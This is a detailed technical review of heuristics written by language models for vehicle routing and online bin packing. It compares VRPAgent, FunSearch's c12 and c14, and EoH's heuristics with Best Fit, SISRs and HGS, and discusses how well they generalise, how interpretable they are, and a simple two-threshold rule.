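For some delivery problems, the answer is yes. In the capacitated vehicle routing problem, vehicles with limited space set out from a depot, and each customer gets one visit. The aim is to minimise the total distance. Three human-designed solvers set the standard here:

- Hybrid Genetic Search, or HGS, keeps a population of solutions, combines them and improves each result by local changes.
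- LKH3 extends LKH to problems with vehicles and other constraints.
- SISRs, published by Christiaens and Vanden Berghe in 2020, repeatedly removes short stretches of neighbouring routes and puts the customers back.

In *VRPAgent*, Hottung, Berto and colleagues (2025) kept SISRs' general scheme but had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the code that chooses which customers to remove from the current routes and the code that decides the order in which they go back. Ordinary code then puts each customer in the available place with the best objective value and checks that no vehicle is overloaded, so poor model-written code can waste time but can't produce an invalid route. They scored each candidate on 64 instances with 500 customers, for 20 seconds each. They ran the whole search ten times per problem and picked the winner on a separate validation set.

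They then compared the winner with the established solvers on new instances, using one processor core. VRPAgent, SISRs and HGS ran for the same length of time, while LKH3 ran longer. The numbers are average total distances, so lower is better.

| Customers | Time for VRPAgent, SISRs and HGS | VRPAgent | SISRs | HGS | LKH3 (time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 minute | 36.60 | 36.65 | 36.66 | 37.25 (3 minutes) |
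| 1,000 | 2 minutes | 41.06 | 41.14 | 41.51 | 42.16 (7 minutes) |
| 2,000 | 4 minutes | 55.98 | 56.04 | 57.38 | 58.12 (24 minutes) |

VRPAgent's routes were 0.2 percent shorter than HGS's at 500 customers and 2.4 percent shorter at 2,000. They were only 0.1 to 0.2 percent shorter than SISRs's, but the difference was statistically significant at every size. VRPAgent also beat SISRs by 0.2 to 0.3 percent when customers had time windows, and by 0.1 to 0.3 percent in a variant where vehicles may skip customers and collect prizes from the rest. A neural method that needs a GPU was slightly better than VRPAgent at 500 customers in all three problems.

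On the same delivery instances, the constructive rules from EoH and ReEvo did much worse, producing routes 20 to 28 percent longer than those of SISRs. The comparison puts these rules at a disadvantage because they ran for less than a second. But when ReEvo's heuristic ran inside an ant colony search with the same time as SISRs, its routes were still 10 to 14 percent longer. Hottung and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier work partly to asking the model for small pieces of code with no strong overall method around them.

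Part of VRPAgent's strength comes from human design. To see how much the model added, Hottung and colleagues put the hand-written removal and ordering steps from SISRs into VRPAgent's scheme and compared the two versions on the development instances. The model's steps gave better results on all three problems. Three of the co-authors, with long experience designing such heuristics, judged the new ones novel as a whole but thought some components probably came from the literature, including SISRs.

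Random instances are the most favourable test for a heuristic evolved on random instances. The X set of CVRPLIB, a standard library, contains 100 instances that are more varied, with 100 to 1,000 customers, many of them in clusters. Hottung and colleagues evolved a new heuristic for this set on 128 separate instances with similar features. Its solutions were on average 0.194 percent worse than the best known, against 0.229 percent for SISRs, and it beat SISRs on 71 instances, lost on 26 and tied on 3. The difference was not significant on instances with fewer than 250 customers. Hottung and colleagues did not report results for HGS on this set. HGS may well have been harder to beat than SISRs, since most X instances have at most 500 customers and HGS falls behind SISRs mainly above that size.

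A 20-round search with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost almost 20 dollars, and gpt-oss, an open model, reached nearly the same quality for less than 2 dollars. The code and the best heuristics are public, so anyone can repeat the tests.

Several other groups have also left the overall method to people and the critical steps to the model. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (2026) describes a series of such systems and notes that confining the model to key operations reduces the number of invalid programs. *PyVRP+* (Malik, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to HGS itself. For the travelling salesman problem, *LLM-Driven Joint Evolution of Coupled Heuristics Components for Routing Optimization* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evolves two linked parts of a guided local search, the starting tour and the penalties that move the search out of local optima. The result was best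 or tied for best on 28 of 29 TSPLIB instances and on all 12 from CVRPLIB. Concorde's developers and others have already found the optimal tour for every TSPLIB instance, so a new heuristic can beat Concorde there only on speed, not on quality.

Companies report larger gains. In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues wrote that AlphaEvolve had improved warehouse routing at FM Logistic by 10.4 percent, saving over 15,000 kilometres a year. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes FM Logistic's chief information officer, who called the baseline "already highly optimized". Neither announcement names the earlier method or gives any problem instances. Since VRPAgent's lead over SISRs was a fraction of a percent, a gain of 10 percent suggests that FM Logistic's earlier method was some way from the best available, or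 that its warehouses have features that standard solvers handle badly. The saving can be real in either case, but it is weak evidence that AlphaEvolve beat the best human designs.

### Why the cap set needed no average

FunSearch's best-known mathematical result, found with Codey in 2023, is a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The largest known before that had 496. Each point has eight coordinates, each of them 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3^8 = 6,561 points to choose from. Three of them form a line if they add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate, and a cap set is a set of points that contains no line. In two dimensions, for example, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set.

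Anyone who has the list of 512 points can check it in moments. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a short program goes through the 130,816 pairs and confirms that the third point is never in the set. If the check succeeds, there is a cap set of at least 512 points in eight dimensions, and no later experiment can change that. (The check does not establish whether a larger one exists.)

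The only aim was to do well on this one case, so it does not matter if the program that built the set is overfitted or useless in nine dimensions, or that most runs of the search never found the set.

AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are mostly single constructions. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, beating the previous record of 592. The programs behind such results are usually search heuristics, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, and they only need to work once. Google also lists an improved lower bound for the travelling salesman problem among AlphaEvolve's records, but this is a theorem about how hard it is to approximate the shortest tour and does not help find shorter tours.

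Anyone can also check a delivery route by adding up its distances and its vehicles' loads. If a model-written heuristic finds a shorter route than any known for a public instance, the record stands however it was found. But VRPAgent's main claim is that it finds shorter routes on average than SISRs in the same time. That result depends on which instances are averaged, how well SISRs is set up and how fast each program's code runs. For a user, it also depends on whether the next instance resembles the ones tested. Publishing the code lets others repeat the measurement, but they can't settle the claim by checking a single list, as they can with the cap set.

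The table lists the wins. Each heuristic's developers ran the comparison themselves, except at FM Logistic, where the result comes from the company and Google.

| Problem | Model-written heuristic | What it beat | Margin | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing jobs in data centres | AlphaEvolve's function (by 2024, model not named) | Google's previous function | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Part of the live scheduler |
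| Splitting matrix multiplications | AlphaEvolve's heuristic (2025, Gemini) | Expert-designed heuristic | Operation 23% faster | Speed is the score |
| One machine, 20 to 500 jobs | MDD Challenger (2025, Mixtral 8x7B) | MDD | Gap smaller by 0.07 to 0.35 points | Under 1 millisecond, 4 to 5 times MDD's at 100 jobs or more |
| Job shop | Evolved dispatching rules (2026, GPT-5.4) | Best of four classical rules | Finish 4 to 7% sooner | About a third less |
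| Deliveries, 500 to 2,000 customers | VRPAgent (2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash) | SISRs | Routes 0.1 to 0.2% shorter | Equal, 1 to 4 minutes |
| Deliveries, 500 to 2,000 customers | VRPAgent (2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash) | HGS | Routes 0.2 to 2.4% shorter | Equal, 1 to 4 minutes |
| Warehouse routing | AlphaEvolve's heuristic (2026, Gemini) | FM Logistic's earlier method | 10.4% | Not published |
| Cap set in eight dimensions | FunSearch's program (2023, Codey) | Largest known set, 496 points | 512 points | Irrelevant to the claim |

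## Do the winning bin-packing heuristics work on other instances?

Most of them do not. The heuristics that FunSearch and EoH produced for online bin packing clearly beat Best Fit on new lists from the distributions their developers chose. When other researchers changed the item sizes and bin capacities, most of these heuristics did worse than Best Fit, and one of them, c14, often needed about twice as many bins as Best Fit.

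### The original wins

In 2023 FunSearch, using Codey, produced the heuristics c12 for uniform item sizes and c14 for Weibull ones. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested c12 on four public sets, OR1 to OR4, and c14 on three sets of Weibull lists. The last two columns give the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds the L2 lower bound.

| Test set | Lists | Items per list | Best Fit | FunSearch heuristic |
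|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 20 | 120 | 5.81 | 5.30 (c12) |
| OR2 | 20 | 250 | 6.06 | 4.19 (c12) |
| OR3 | 20 | 500 | 5.37 | 3.11 (c12) |
| OR4 | 20 | 1,000 | 4.94 | 2.47 (c12) |
| Weibull 5k | 5 | 5,000 | 3.98 | 0.68 (c14) |
| Weibull 10k | 5 | 10,000 | 3.90 | 0.32 (c14) |
| Weibull 100k | 5 | 100,000 | 3.79 | 0.03 (c14) |

The advantage grows with the length of the list. An OR1 list needs about 48 bins, so c12's lead of half a percentage point saves roughly five bins over all 20 lists. An OR4 list needs about 400 bins, and c12 saves about ten on each list. A Weibull list of 5,000 items needs about 2,000 bins. On such a list, Best Fit uses about 80 more bins than the bound, and c14 uses about 14 more.

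EoH followed in 2024, using GPT-3.5-turbo. Liu and colleagues ran the search on five Weibull lists of 5,000 items with a bin capacity of 100, as FunSearch had done for c14. On lists of 5,000 items, their heuristic and c14 were both 0.80 percent above the bound, compared with 4.08 percent for Best Fit. EoH's heuristic did better than c14 on lists of 1,000 items (2.24 percent against 3.78 percent), but c14 did better on lists of 10,000 (0.33 percent against 0.61 percent).

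These wins held up when Sim and colleagues ran the published code on Weibull lists of 5,000 items. They measured an excess of 4.14 percent for Best Fit, 0.69 percent for c14 and 0.75 percent for EoH. But the evidence came from a narrow set of lists, which later systems kept using. For example, *In-the-loop Hyper-Parameter Optimization for LLM-Based Automated Design of Heuristics* (2024) describes a search on five Weibull lists of the same length and capacity, with EoH as the baseline.

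### Changing only the length or the capacity

Even on its own distribution, c12 beats Best Fit only when the list is long enough. Herrmann and Pallez generated 1,000 lists of items with sizes from 20 to 100. With 500 items per list, c12 used 2.0 percent fewer bins than Best Fit on average, but with fewer than about 90 items it did worse.

The heuristic c14 is sensitive to the bin capacity. Liu and colleagues tested it on Weibull lists with five capacities from 100 to 500. On lists of 1,000 items, its excess rose steadily from 3.78 percent at capacity 100 to 6.75 percent at capacity 500, while Best Fit stayed between 4.4 and 4.9 percent. c14 did worse than Best Fit from capacity 300 upwards. On lists of 5,000 items or more, it did better than Best Fit at every capacity.

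EoH's own heuristic did much better on this test. At 1,000 items, its excess was between 2.10 and 2.24 percent at all five capacities. Its average over all 15 combinations of length and capacity was 1.18 percent, against 2.23 for c14 and 4.13 for Best Fit. Liu and colleagues describe this as excellent generalisation. But Best Fit's excess hardly changed with the capacity, which suggests that the item sizes grew in proportion to the bins. If so, changing the capacity only rescaled the instances, and the test could not show how well the heuristic handles a different mix of sizes.

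### The re-test on 6,064 instances

Sim and colleagues presented a much broader test at the EvoSTAR conference in Trieste in April 2025. They compared five model-written heuristics with five human-designed ones. Besides c12, c14 and EoH's best heuristic, the model-written group included two less well-known ones:

- FS2 is another product of FunSearch, from the same training lists as c12.
- EoC comes from a version of EoH in which the model wrote code without first describing the idea in words.

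The human-designed rules were First Fit, Best Fit, Worst Fit, Next Fit and Almost Worst Fit. Next Fit keeps only one bin open at a time, and Almost Worst Fit tries the second-emptiest bin before the emptiest.

The 6,064 instances came from 12 datasets published by other researchers, and 3,840 of them are from a single randomly generated collection. Bin capacities range from 50 to 1.5 million, and the number of items ranges from a few dozen to a million. Some datasets were originally for offline packing and list items in an order that suits an optimal packing, so Sim and colleagues shuffled the items in those datasets. They left out OR1 and OR2 because the FunSearch runs had used the same distributions for training and selection.

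The table gives the ranks they report by excess bins over the whole collection.

| Heuristic | Origin | Rank of 10 | Results on the 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | Human-designed | 1 | Best or joint best on 10 |
| c12 | FunSearch, uniform sizes | 2 | Joint best on 1 |
| EoC | EoH without descriptions, Weibull sizes | 4 | Best on the one Weibull dataset, joint best on another |
| FS2 | FunSearch, uniform sizes | 8 | Best on 1 |
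| EoH | EoH, Weibull sizes | 8 | Never best, never worst |
| Next Fit | Human-designed | 9 | Never best |
| c14 | FunSearch, Weibull sizes | 10 | Worst on all 12 |

Sim and colleagues rank FS2 eighth in their discussion of the benchmark but EoH eighth in their conclusions. Next Fit and c14 hold the last two places, so whichever of FS2 and EoH was not eighth must have ranked higher. Either way, both were well behind Best Fit.

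Best Fit's average excess was 5.85 percent and c14's was 113.21 percent. For a list that needs 100 bins, these averages correspond to about 106 bins for Best Fit and 213 for c14. The code is not at fault, because it performed as reported in the same test program on the distribution it was trained on. c14 came last even on the one dataset, of the 12, made up of 29 Weibull lists with the same capacity as its training data, 100, but different Weibull parameters.

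The good result for c12 is more encouraging, although c12 probably does well partly because its special cases rarely apply to unfamiliar lists. They apply only when an item would leave a gap of at most 21 units. Such gaps are rare in bins with capacities in the thousands, so c12 packs these bins almost exactly as First Fit does.

EoC's fourth place contradicts its earlier results. Liu and colleagues had measured EoC at 3.23 percent above the lower bound on Weibull lists of the length used in the search, but at 149 percent above it on lists of 1,000 items, and concluded that it had overfitted. The published code can hardly produce a number that high, because in FunSearch's packing loop EoC opens a new bin only when the item fits in no open one. Any rule like that leaves at most one bin half full or less, so it can exceed the lower bound by at most about 100 percent. Liu and colleagues probably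 ran a different version of EoC or used a different loop around it, which can also change the score.

### Were badly chosen numbers to blame?

The evolved heuristics contain many constants, such as the thresholds in c12 and the exponents in c14. If the search had found a good formula with poor constants, retuning them might fix the heuristic. Sim and colleagues tested this by retuning with irace on five new lists per heuristic. For EoC, which has only two constants, they tried every combination within a small range and found nothing better than the original.

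Tuning made little difference across the 12 datasets. The average excess fell by 0.63 percent for FS2 and 0.88 percent for c14, and rose by 2.50 percent for c12 and 1.01 percent for EoH. On the home distributions, tuning barely changed c14 and EoH, but it raised c12's excess on the long lists of OR4 from 2.47 to 5.16 percent, slightly worse than Best Fit's 4.94. Five lists were probably too few for irace to distinguish good thresholds from lucky ones, since two versions of c12 may differ by less than one bin on a short list.

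Sim and colleagues tuned the heuristics on lists drawn from the same distributions as the original training lists, then scored them on everything else. The results show that FunSearch and EoH had already found good constants for their own distributions. They don't establish Sim and colleagues' suggestion that the heuristics are so specialised that no amount of tuning would help, because the experiment did not test whether c14 would recover if tuned on, say, the Weibull dataset where it came last.

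### Finding the instances that each heuristic wins

A heuristic that ranks low on average can still be excellent on some kinds of list. To look for such cases, Sim and colleagues started from random lists of items with sizes between 20 and 100 and used an evolutionary algorithm to rearrange the items until one chosen heuristic needed fewer bins than all nine others. They collected 100 such lists for each heuristic except Next Fit, for which they found none, giving 900 lists in total.

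They then applied instance space analysis, a method for drawing a two-dimensional map on which similar instances lie close together. It worked as follows:

1. They treated each list as a time series, with the item sizes as successive values, and computed 209 statistical features of it.
2. They selected the 10 most informative features.
3. They projected those 10 numbers onto two coordinates, chosen so that the features and the performance of the heuristics change as evenly as possible across the map.
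4. They marked each list with the heuristic that had won it.

On the map, the lists where model-written heuristics win are mostly separate from those where human-designed rules win, with some overlap in the middle. Each of the three heuristics from Weibull training wins in its own region, away from Best Fit's. Best Fit, c12 and FS2 win in the same region, which is consistent with the similar scores of c12 and Best Fit on the public datasets.

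So each of these heuristics is the best choice for some lists. The map can't show how common such lists are, because Sim and colleagues produced 100 for every heuristic, regardless of how hard they were to find.

They also tested each heuristic on the 800 lists it was not evolved to win. The table gives the share of those lists on which it came within 1 or 2 percent of the winner, and the same share for the public datasets.

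| Heuristic | Evolved lists, within 2% | Evolved lists, within 1% | Public datasets, within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 53% | 12% | 40% |
| First Fit | 40% | 9% | 20% |
| c12 | 77% | 20% | 30% |
| FS2 | 78% | 28% | 27% |
| EoC | 45% | 10% | 13% |
| EoH | 5% | 1% | 1.3% |
| c14 | 0% | 0% | 0.07% |

c12 and FS2, the two heuristics trained on item sizes from 20 to 100, are the most dependable on the evolved lists, where FS2 goes from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. Sim and colleagues attribute this to the item sizes, which span the same range in every evolved list as in the two heuristics' training lists. Both can handle an unfamiliar order of items, even one designed to favour another heuristic, but they do less well when the sizes change.

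### Do newer models write more general rules?

The heuristics in that re-test came from Codey and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are far behind current models. In *RAISE*, Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) reran EoH, ReEvo and other systems with GPT-5-mini, allowing 1,000 samples each. EoH and ReEvo used five Weibull lists during the search, as before. The researchers then tested the resulting heuristics on 60 datasets, which combined five other item-size distributions with four bin capacities and three list lengths.

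The table shows the percentage of bins above the lower bound for lists of 5,000 items and a capacity of 200.

| Heuristic | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 1.72 | 2.80 | 1.91 | 0.30 | 3.01 | 1.95 |
| EoH | 5.18 | 6.31 | 1.32 | 5.30 | 5.77 | 4.78 |
| ReEvo | 5.47 | 6.54 | 0.71 | 3.01 | 3.22 | 3.79 |
| EoH-S | 2.32 | 3.01 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 2.04 | 1.83 |
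| RAISE | 1.95 | 2.91 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 1.92 | 1.67 |

EoH and ReEvo did better than Best Fit on lognormal sizes and worse on the other four distributions. On average, they also did worse than Best Fit at every capacity on lists of 5,000 and 10,000 items. A stronger model alone therefore did not fix the poor performance on other instances, as the search still selected heuristics by how well they did on five Weibull lists.

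The methods in the last two rows changed the training lists. EoH-S, a variant of EoH, trains on 128 varied lists. RAISE starts with five Weibull lists. Every five generations, a search that does not use a language model looks for a list that the current best heuristic packs badly and that is within a fixed distance of one of the original lists, then adds it to the training set. Both methods beat Best Fit on average at every capacity on lists of 5,000 items or more. On lists of 1,000 items, RAISE lost to Best Fit at three of the four capacities.

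This is the best evidence so far that a model can write a packing rule that is slightly better than Best Fit on many distributions, including ones it was not trained on. Averaged over all 60 datasets, RAISE's excess was 1.95 percent and Best Fit's about 2.10. The lead also depends on the permitted distance. Liu, Figalli and colleagues report results for four distances, and on the lists in the table the averages were 2.86, 1.67, 2.02 and 1.93 percent, so two of the four settings lost to Best Fit. Their main comparison uses the setting that scored 1.67, which was the best of the four on some of the same test lists, so the lead may be partly due to that choice.

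### Running the search again for each distribution

A good reply to all of these re-tests is that nobody designed c14 for bins of capacity 1.5 million, and a user with different items can run the search again on those items. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had this use in mind when they predicted that "automatically tailored algorithms will soon become common practice". Repeating the search is also fairly reliable on a fixed distribution. All of their bin-packing runs beat the baseline, and three runs of EoH by Liu and colleagues ended at 0.68, 0.67 and 0.62 percent above the bound on Weibull lists of 5,000 items.

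The most careful test of this approach uses real data. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, had Claude Opus 5 write rules for assigning virtual machines to physical ones in Microsoft's Azure cloud. This is online bin packing with two capacities per bin, as in Google's data centres. The baseline, which resembles Best Fit, puts each virtual machine on the physical machine that it would leave fullest.

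They wanted rules that rarely do worse than the baseline, so they did not score candidates by their average. For each workload I, they ran both rules and computed the difference

$$\Delta(I) = H'(I) - H(I)$$

where H(I) is the number of machines that the baseline uses and H'(I) is the number that the new rule uses. The score is the average of Δ over the worst 5 percent of workloads, the ones where the new rule compares least favourably. If even that average is below zero, the overall average must be too. After the search they ran the finished rule on about 28,000 new workloads and calculated an upper limit for the score at 99 percent confidence. A rule passed only if that limit was also below zero.

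All five searches produced a rule that passed. On average the rules used 8.5 percent fewer machines than the baseline, and they saved 4.9 percent on the worst 5 percent of workloads. The best rule saved 9.0 percent, while an established human-designed alternative meant to be robust saved 0.1 percent. This is strong evidence that a model can write a rule that works reliably on one kind of workload, although Karimi and colleagues stress that the guarantee covers only the distribution the workloads came from.

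The same method failed on a synthetic packing problem with two capacities, where the baseline was First Fit. The new rules beat First Fit on average, but none of the five passed the test, and neither did any produced with GPT-4o-mini or Claude Sonnet 5.5. The rules lost to First Fit on only 0.08 percent of the new workloads, so they probably failed because they often tied with it. A rule that fails the test may still be good, but the user has no guarantee.

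Sim and colleagues accept that there will always be a trade-off between specialist and generalist heuristics, but they argue that a narrow gain may not be worth the money and energy. They cite the estimated cost of FunSearch's admissible-set search and its energy use of 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours. This objection has weakened since then. EoH needed about 2,000 requests to a cheap model, and Karimi and colleagues limited each search to 30 dollars.

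On a Weibull list of 5,000 items, c14 uses about 70 fewer bins than Best Fit. If a bin costs one dollar, a search costing 1,400 dollars, the top of FunSearch's estimate, would recover its cost after about 20 such lists, and one costing 30 dollars would do so on the first.

The larger problem is the risk that the items change without anyone noticing. At the average excess for each rule in the re-test by Sim and colleagues, c14 would use over 2,100 more bins than Best Fit on a list that needs 2,000. One such list would cancel the savings from about 30 lists that suit c14. A company can limit this risk by replaying its recent items under both rules, which takes little computing time, and switching back to Best Fit when the evolved rule no longer uses fewer bins. Before relying on a specialized rule again, it would need to run a new search and test the result on lists the search had not used.

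## What idea did the winning bin-packing heuristics contain, and was it new?

The winning heuristics avoid leaving small gaps in bins. They put an item into a partly filled bin if it would fill the bin almost completely or leave enough room for another item, and otherwise they open a new bin. On long lists with few small items, this works better than Best Fit. The idea was not new in 2023. A rule with two adjustable numbers, based on the same idea, beats the model-written heuristics on the distributions those heuristics were developed for.

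Most of the evidence comes from Herrmann and Pallez, who analyzed c12, c14 and EoH's heuristic in a paper written in October 2025 and revised in June 2026. They wanted to test claims by Romera-Paredes and colleagues that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable and that FunSearch makes new discoveries.

### What c12's if-statements do

Under c12, a bin's score depends only on the gap, the space that would be left in the bin after adding the item. Ten conditions on the gap and a default determine the score.

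| Gap | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Most of the table has no effect. Items are at most 100 units and bins hold 150, so an unused bin always has a gap of at least 50 and scores 0.99. An unused bin is always available, so a bin with a gap of 8 to 21 is never chosen. Six of the ten conditions cover those gaps and could be replaced by one. Bins with larger gaps all tie at 0.99, and the packing loop then takes the earliest one, as First Fit does.

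So c12 works much like a simple rule that takes the tightest fit if some bin would have a gap of 7 or less, otherwise uses First Fit among the bins that would have a gap above 21, and opens a new bin if there are none. Herrmann and Pallez wrote out this rule and compared it with c12 on 1,000 lists of 500 items. The two used the same number of bins on 68.8 percent of the lists and never differed by more than one bin.

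The rule works because no item in these lists is smaller than 20. A gap of 15 will stay empty however many items follow, and Best Fit creates such gaps freely. c12 leaves the bin open instead and waits for an item that fits better. (A gap of 20 or 21 isn't strictly dead, but only one or two of the 81 possible sizes would fit into it.)

Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who developed FunSearch, had already noted in their *Nature* paper that several of the evolved heuristics use the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight. Otherwise, these heuristics usually choose a bin with more space left over, which avoids leaving small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill. Herrmann and Pallez added the exact thresholds and explained why they have those values.

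### Why c14's code does not reveal its behaviour

c14 is only four lines long, but it is much harder to follow. With s and r as before for the item's size and the room left in a bin, and c for the bin capacity, the calculation has three steps:

1. Give every bin the value

$$f(r) = \frac{(r-c)^2}{s} + \frac{r^2}{s^2} + \frac{r^2}{s^3}$$

2. Reverse the sign for every bin that the item would not fill exactly.
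3. Subtract from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list.

For typical items, f falls as r grows over nearly the whole range, so fuller bins have larger values. After step 2, a bin that the item fills exactly has a positive score and all the others have negative scores, with unused bins closest to zero. Without step 3, c14 would therefore open a new bin whenever there is no exact fit. Step 3 changes this behaviour by making a bin's score depend on its neighbour.

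For example, an item of size 40 might arrive when each bin has a capacity of 100. Two open bins have 45 and 70 units of room, and an unused bin comes after them in the list.

| | First bin | Second bin | Unused bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room left | 45 | 70 | 100 |
| Score after step 2 | −76.9 | −25.6 | −6.4 |
| Final score | −76.9 | **51.3** | 19.2 |
| Room left, order swapped | 70 | 45 | 100 |
| Score after step 2 | −25.6 | −76.9 | −6.4 |
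| Final score | −25.6 | −51.3 | **70.5** |

With the bins in their original order, c14 puts the item in the bin with 70 units of room. With the same two bins reversed, it opens a new bin. Nothing about packing explains why the order should matter in this way, and no single line of the code shows what the rule does over thousands of items.

Herrmann and Pallez therefore treated c14 as a black box. They packed 50,000 items from the Weibull distribution and compared each of c14's decisions with the one Worst Fit would have made. When neither rule opened a new bin, the two usually chose the same bin. But c14 often opened a new bin when Worst Fit would have used an open one, mostly when the remaining gap would have been under about 20 units. They summarized c14 as a rule that takes an exact fit if there is one, otherwise uses Worst Fit if that leaves more than about 20 units, and otherwise opens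 a new bin. c14 departs noticeably from this approximation, and the number 20 appears nowhere in its code.

EoH's heuristic has a formula too, but each bin's score depends only on that bin. With g for the gap, r − s, the score is

$$\frac{r}{(e^{g}+0.7)\,e^{g}} + \frac{s\sqrt{g}}{r}$$

plus 0.5 if r is more than four times s. The first term is large for a gap of 0 or 1 and then vanishes almost at once. The second is largest when the gap equals the size of the item. For an item of size 40 and bins of capacity 100, an unused bin scores 3.10, and an open bin beats it only with a gap of 0 or 1, or of at least 27. That is the same pattern as in c12 and c14. Herrmann and Pallez call this formula largely hard to explain, which seems a little harsh, since some algebra is enough to get the pattern out of it. But few people would see it by reading the code.

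Whether these programs count as interpretable depends on the standard. Romera-Paredes and colleagues meant that they are easier to read and understand than a list of numbers, which is true. In their work on cap sets, reading the code led them to a useful symmetry. Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, is sceptical of most of the excitement about FunSearch, but considers this exchange between researchers and code its most interesting part and points out that it needed readable code. Herrmann and Pallez set a higher standard, that a reader should be able to predict the method's results from the program. c12 comes close to meeting it, but c14 doesn't.

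For bin packing, the stricter standard is more useful. A company that knows its rule depends on there being few items under 20 can predict that the rule will fail on a new line of small parcels, but nobody could learn of that dependence from c14's code.

### A rule with two thresholds

The common pattern leads to a simple rule with two numbers, a small one a and a larger one b:

1. If the item would leave a gap of at most a in some open bin, put it in the fullest such bin.
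2. Otherwise, consider only the open bins where it would leave at least b, and choose among them with First Fit, Best Fit or Worst Fit.
3. If there are none, open a new bin.

As a priority function, the First Fit version is

$$\text{score}(r) = \begin{cases} c - r + 1 & \text{if } r - s \le a \\ -2 & \text{if } a < r - s < b \\ 1 & \text{if } r - s \ge b \end{cases}$$

with ties going to the earliest bin. An unused bin scores 1 as long as no item is so large that it would leave less than b there, so bins in the middle range always lose to it. c12 is roughly this rule with a = 7 and b = 22, and c14 is a rough version of the one with Worst Fit, a = 0 and b = 21.

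On the four items from the start of the report, with capacity 150, the rule accepts gaps of 7 or less and gaps above 21:

| Item | Gap in the open bins | Decision | Room left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | none open | opens bin 1 | 90 |
| 80 | 10 in bin 1 | not allowed, opens bin 2 | 90, 70 |
| 70 | 20 in bin 1, 0 in bin 2 | bin 2 | 90, 0 |
| 90 | 0 in bin 1 | bin 1 | 0, 0 |

This is the two-bin packing that Best Fit missed, and as before it uses one more bin than Best Fit if the list stops after the 80. Refusing a mediocre fit helps only if a better one comes later, and any space still being held open when the list ends is wasted. That loss is spread over many bins on a long list but can outweigh all the savings on a short one, which is why c12 does worse than Best Fit on short lists.

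The list also needs a suitable mix of sizes. Suppose items of 60 and 80 alternate forever. Best Fit pairs them and leaves 10 units empty in every bin, which is the best possible packing. The two-threshold rule doesn't allow that pairing. It puts the 60s together in twos and gives every 80 its own bin, so it uses three bins for every two that Best Fit uses, however long the list. Herrmann and Pallez say the rule could use c/(c − b) times as many bins as the best packing, which is about 1.17 here, but in this example the ratio is 1.5. Raising a to 10 would fix the rule for this list, so the thresholds have to suit the items.

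### How large is the advantage over c12 and c14?

Herrmann and Pallez tried many combinations of a and b on each distribution and kept the best. The percentages give the average saving in bins.

| Item sizes | Version of the rule | a | b | Saving against model-written rules | Saving against Best Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20 to 100, capacity 150 | First Fit | 5 | 24 | 0.71% (c12) | 2.71% |
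| Weibull, capacity 100 | Worst Fit | 1 | 21 | 0.12% (c14), 0.15% (EoH) | 3.39% |

On a uniform list that needs 200 bins, the margin over c12 is between one and two bins. On a Weibull list that needs 2,000, the margin over c14 is two or three. These differences are small, and the Weibull result is better described as a tie. However, the methods needed very different amounts of computation: minutes on a laptop, compared with thousands of model requests for EoH and around a million for FunSearch.

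One weakness of the comparison is that Herrmann and Pallez probably chose the thresholds on the same lists they used for scoring, since they describe no separate set. Tuning only two whole numbers leaves little room for overfitting, especially since they averaged over at least 100 lists and several neighbouring combinations did about equally well. The 0.71 percent would very likely hold up on new lists, but the 0.12 percent might shrink or disappear. Tuning the rule also used more data than the FunSearch runs did.

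None of this makes c14 a discovery, because the tuned rule only has to match it to show that two numbers are enough. The rule may not even need tuning. In slides for a July 2025 talk, *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) proposed formulas for the thresholds. For uniform sizes, a is a third of the smallest item and b is the smallest item plus one, which gives about 7 and 21 for these lists. For Weibull sizes, the threshold for opening a new bin is the size that 8.4 percent of the items fall below, which is 20 on c14's home distribution. Herrmann and Pallez also ask, perhaps only half seriously, whether two for-loops could replace the genetic search.

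Herrmann and Pallez also ran the rule on other uniform and Weibull distributions, where the best of its three versions beat Best Fit and all the model-written heuristics. But they picked new thresholds for each distribution, while c12, c14 and EoH's heuristic ran unchanged. A fairer comparison would have rerun FunSearch or EoH for every distribution. The result shows that the idea is easy to adapt to new distributions, but they say that with fixed thresholds the rule is as specialised as c12.

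### Had anyone beaten Best Fit on these lists before?

Researchers at Nottingham and elsewhere had been working since 2011 on online packing for a known uniform distribution with a minimum size above zero. Herrmann and Pallez write that, as far as they know, nobody had studied this case or the Weibull one, but they are wrong about the uniform case.

In *Policy Matrix Evolution for Generation of Heuristics*, Özcan and Parkes (2011) made a table with a score for each combination of item size and remaining room in a bin, and used a genetic algorithm to adjust the scores. With bins of capacity 20 and items of size 5 to 10, Best Fit filled its bins to 91.5 percent on average, and the best evolved table filled them to 98.4 percent.

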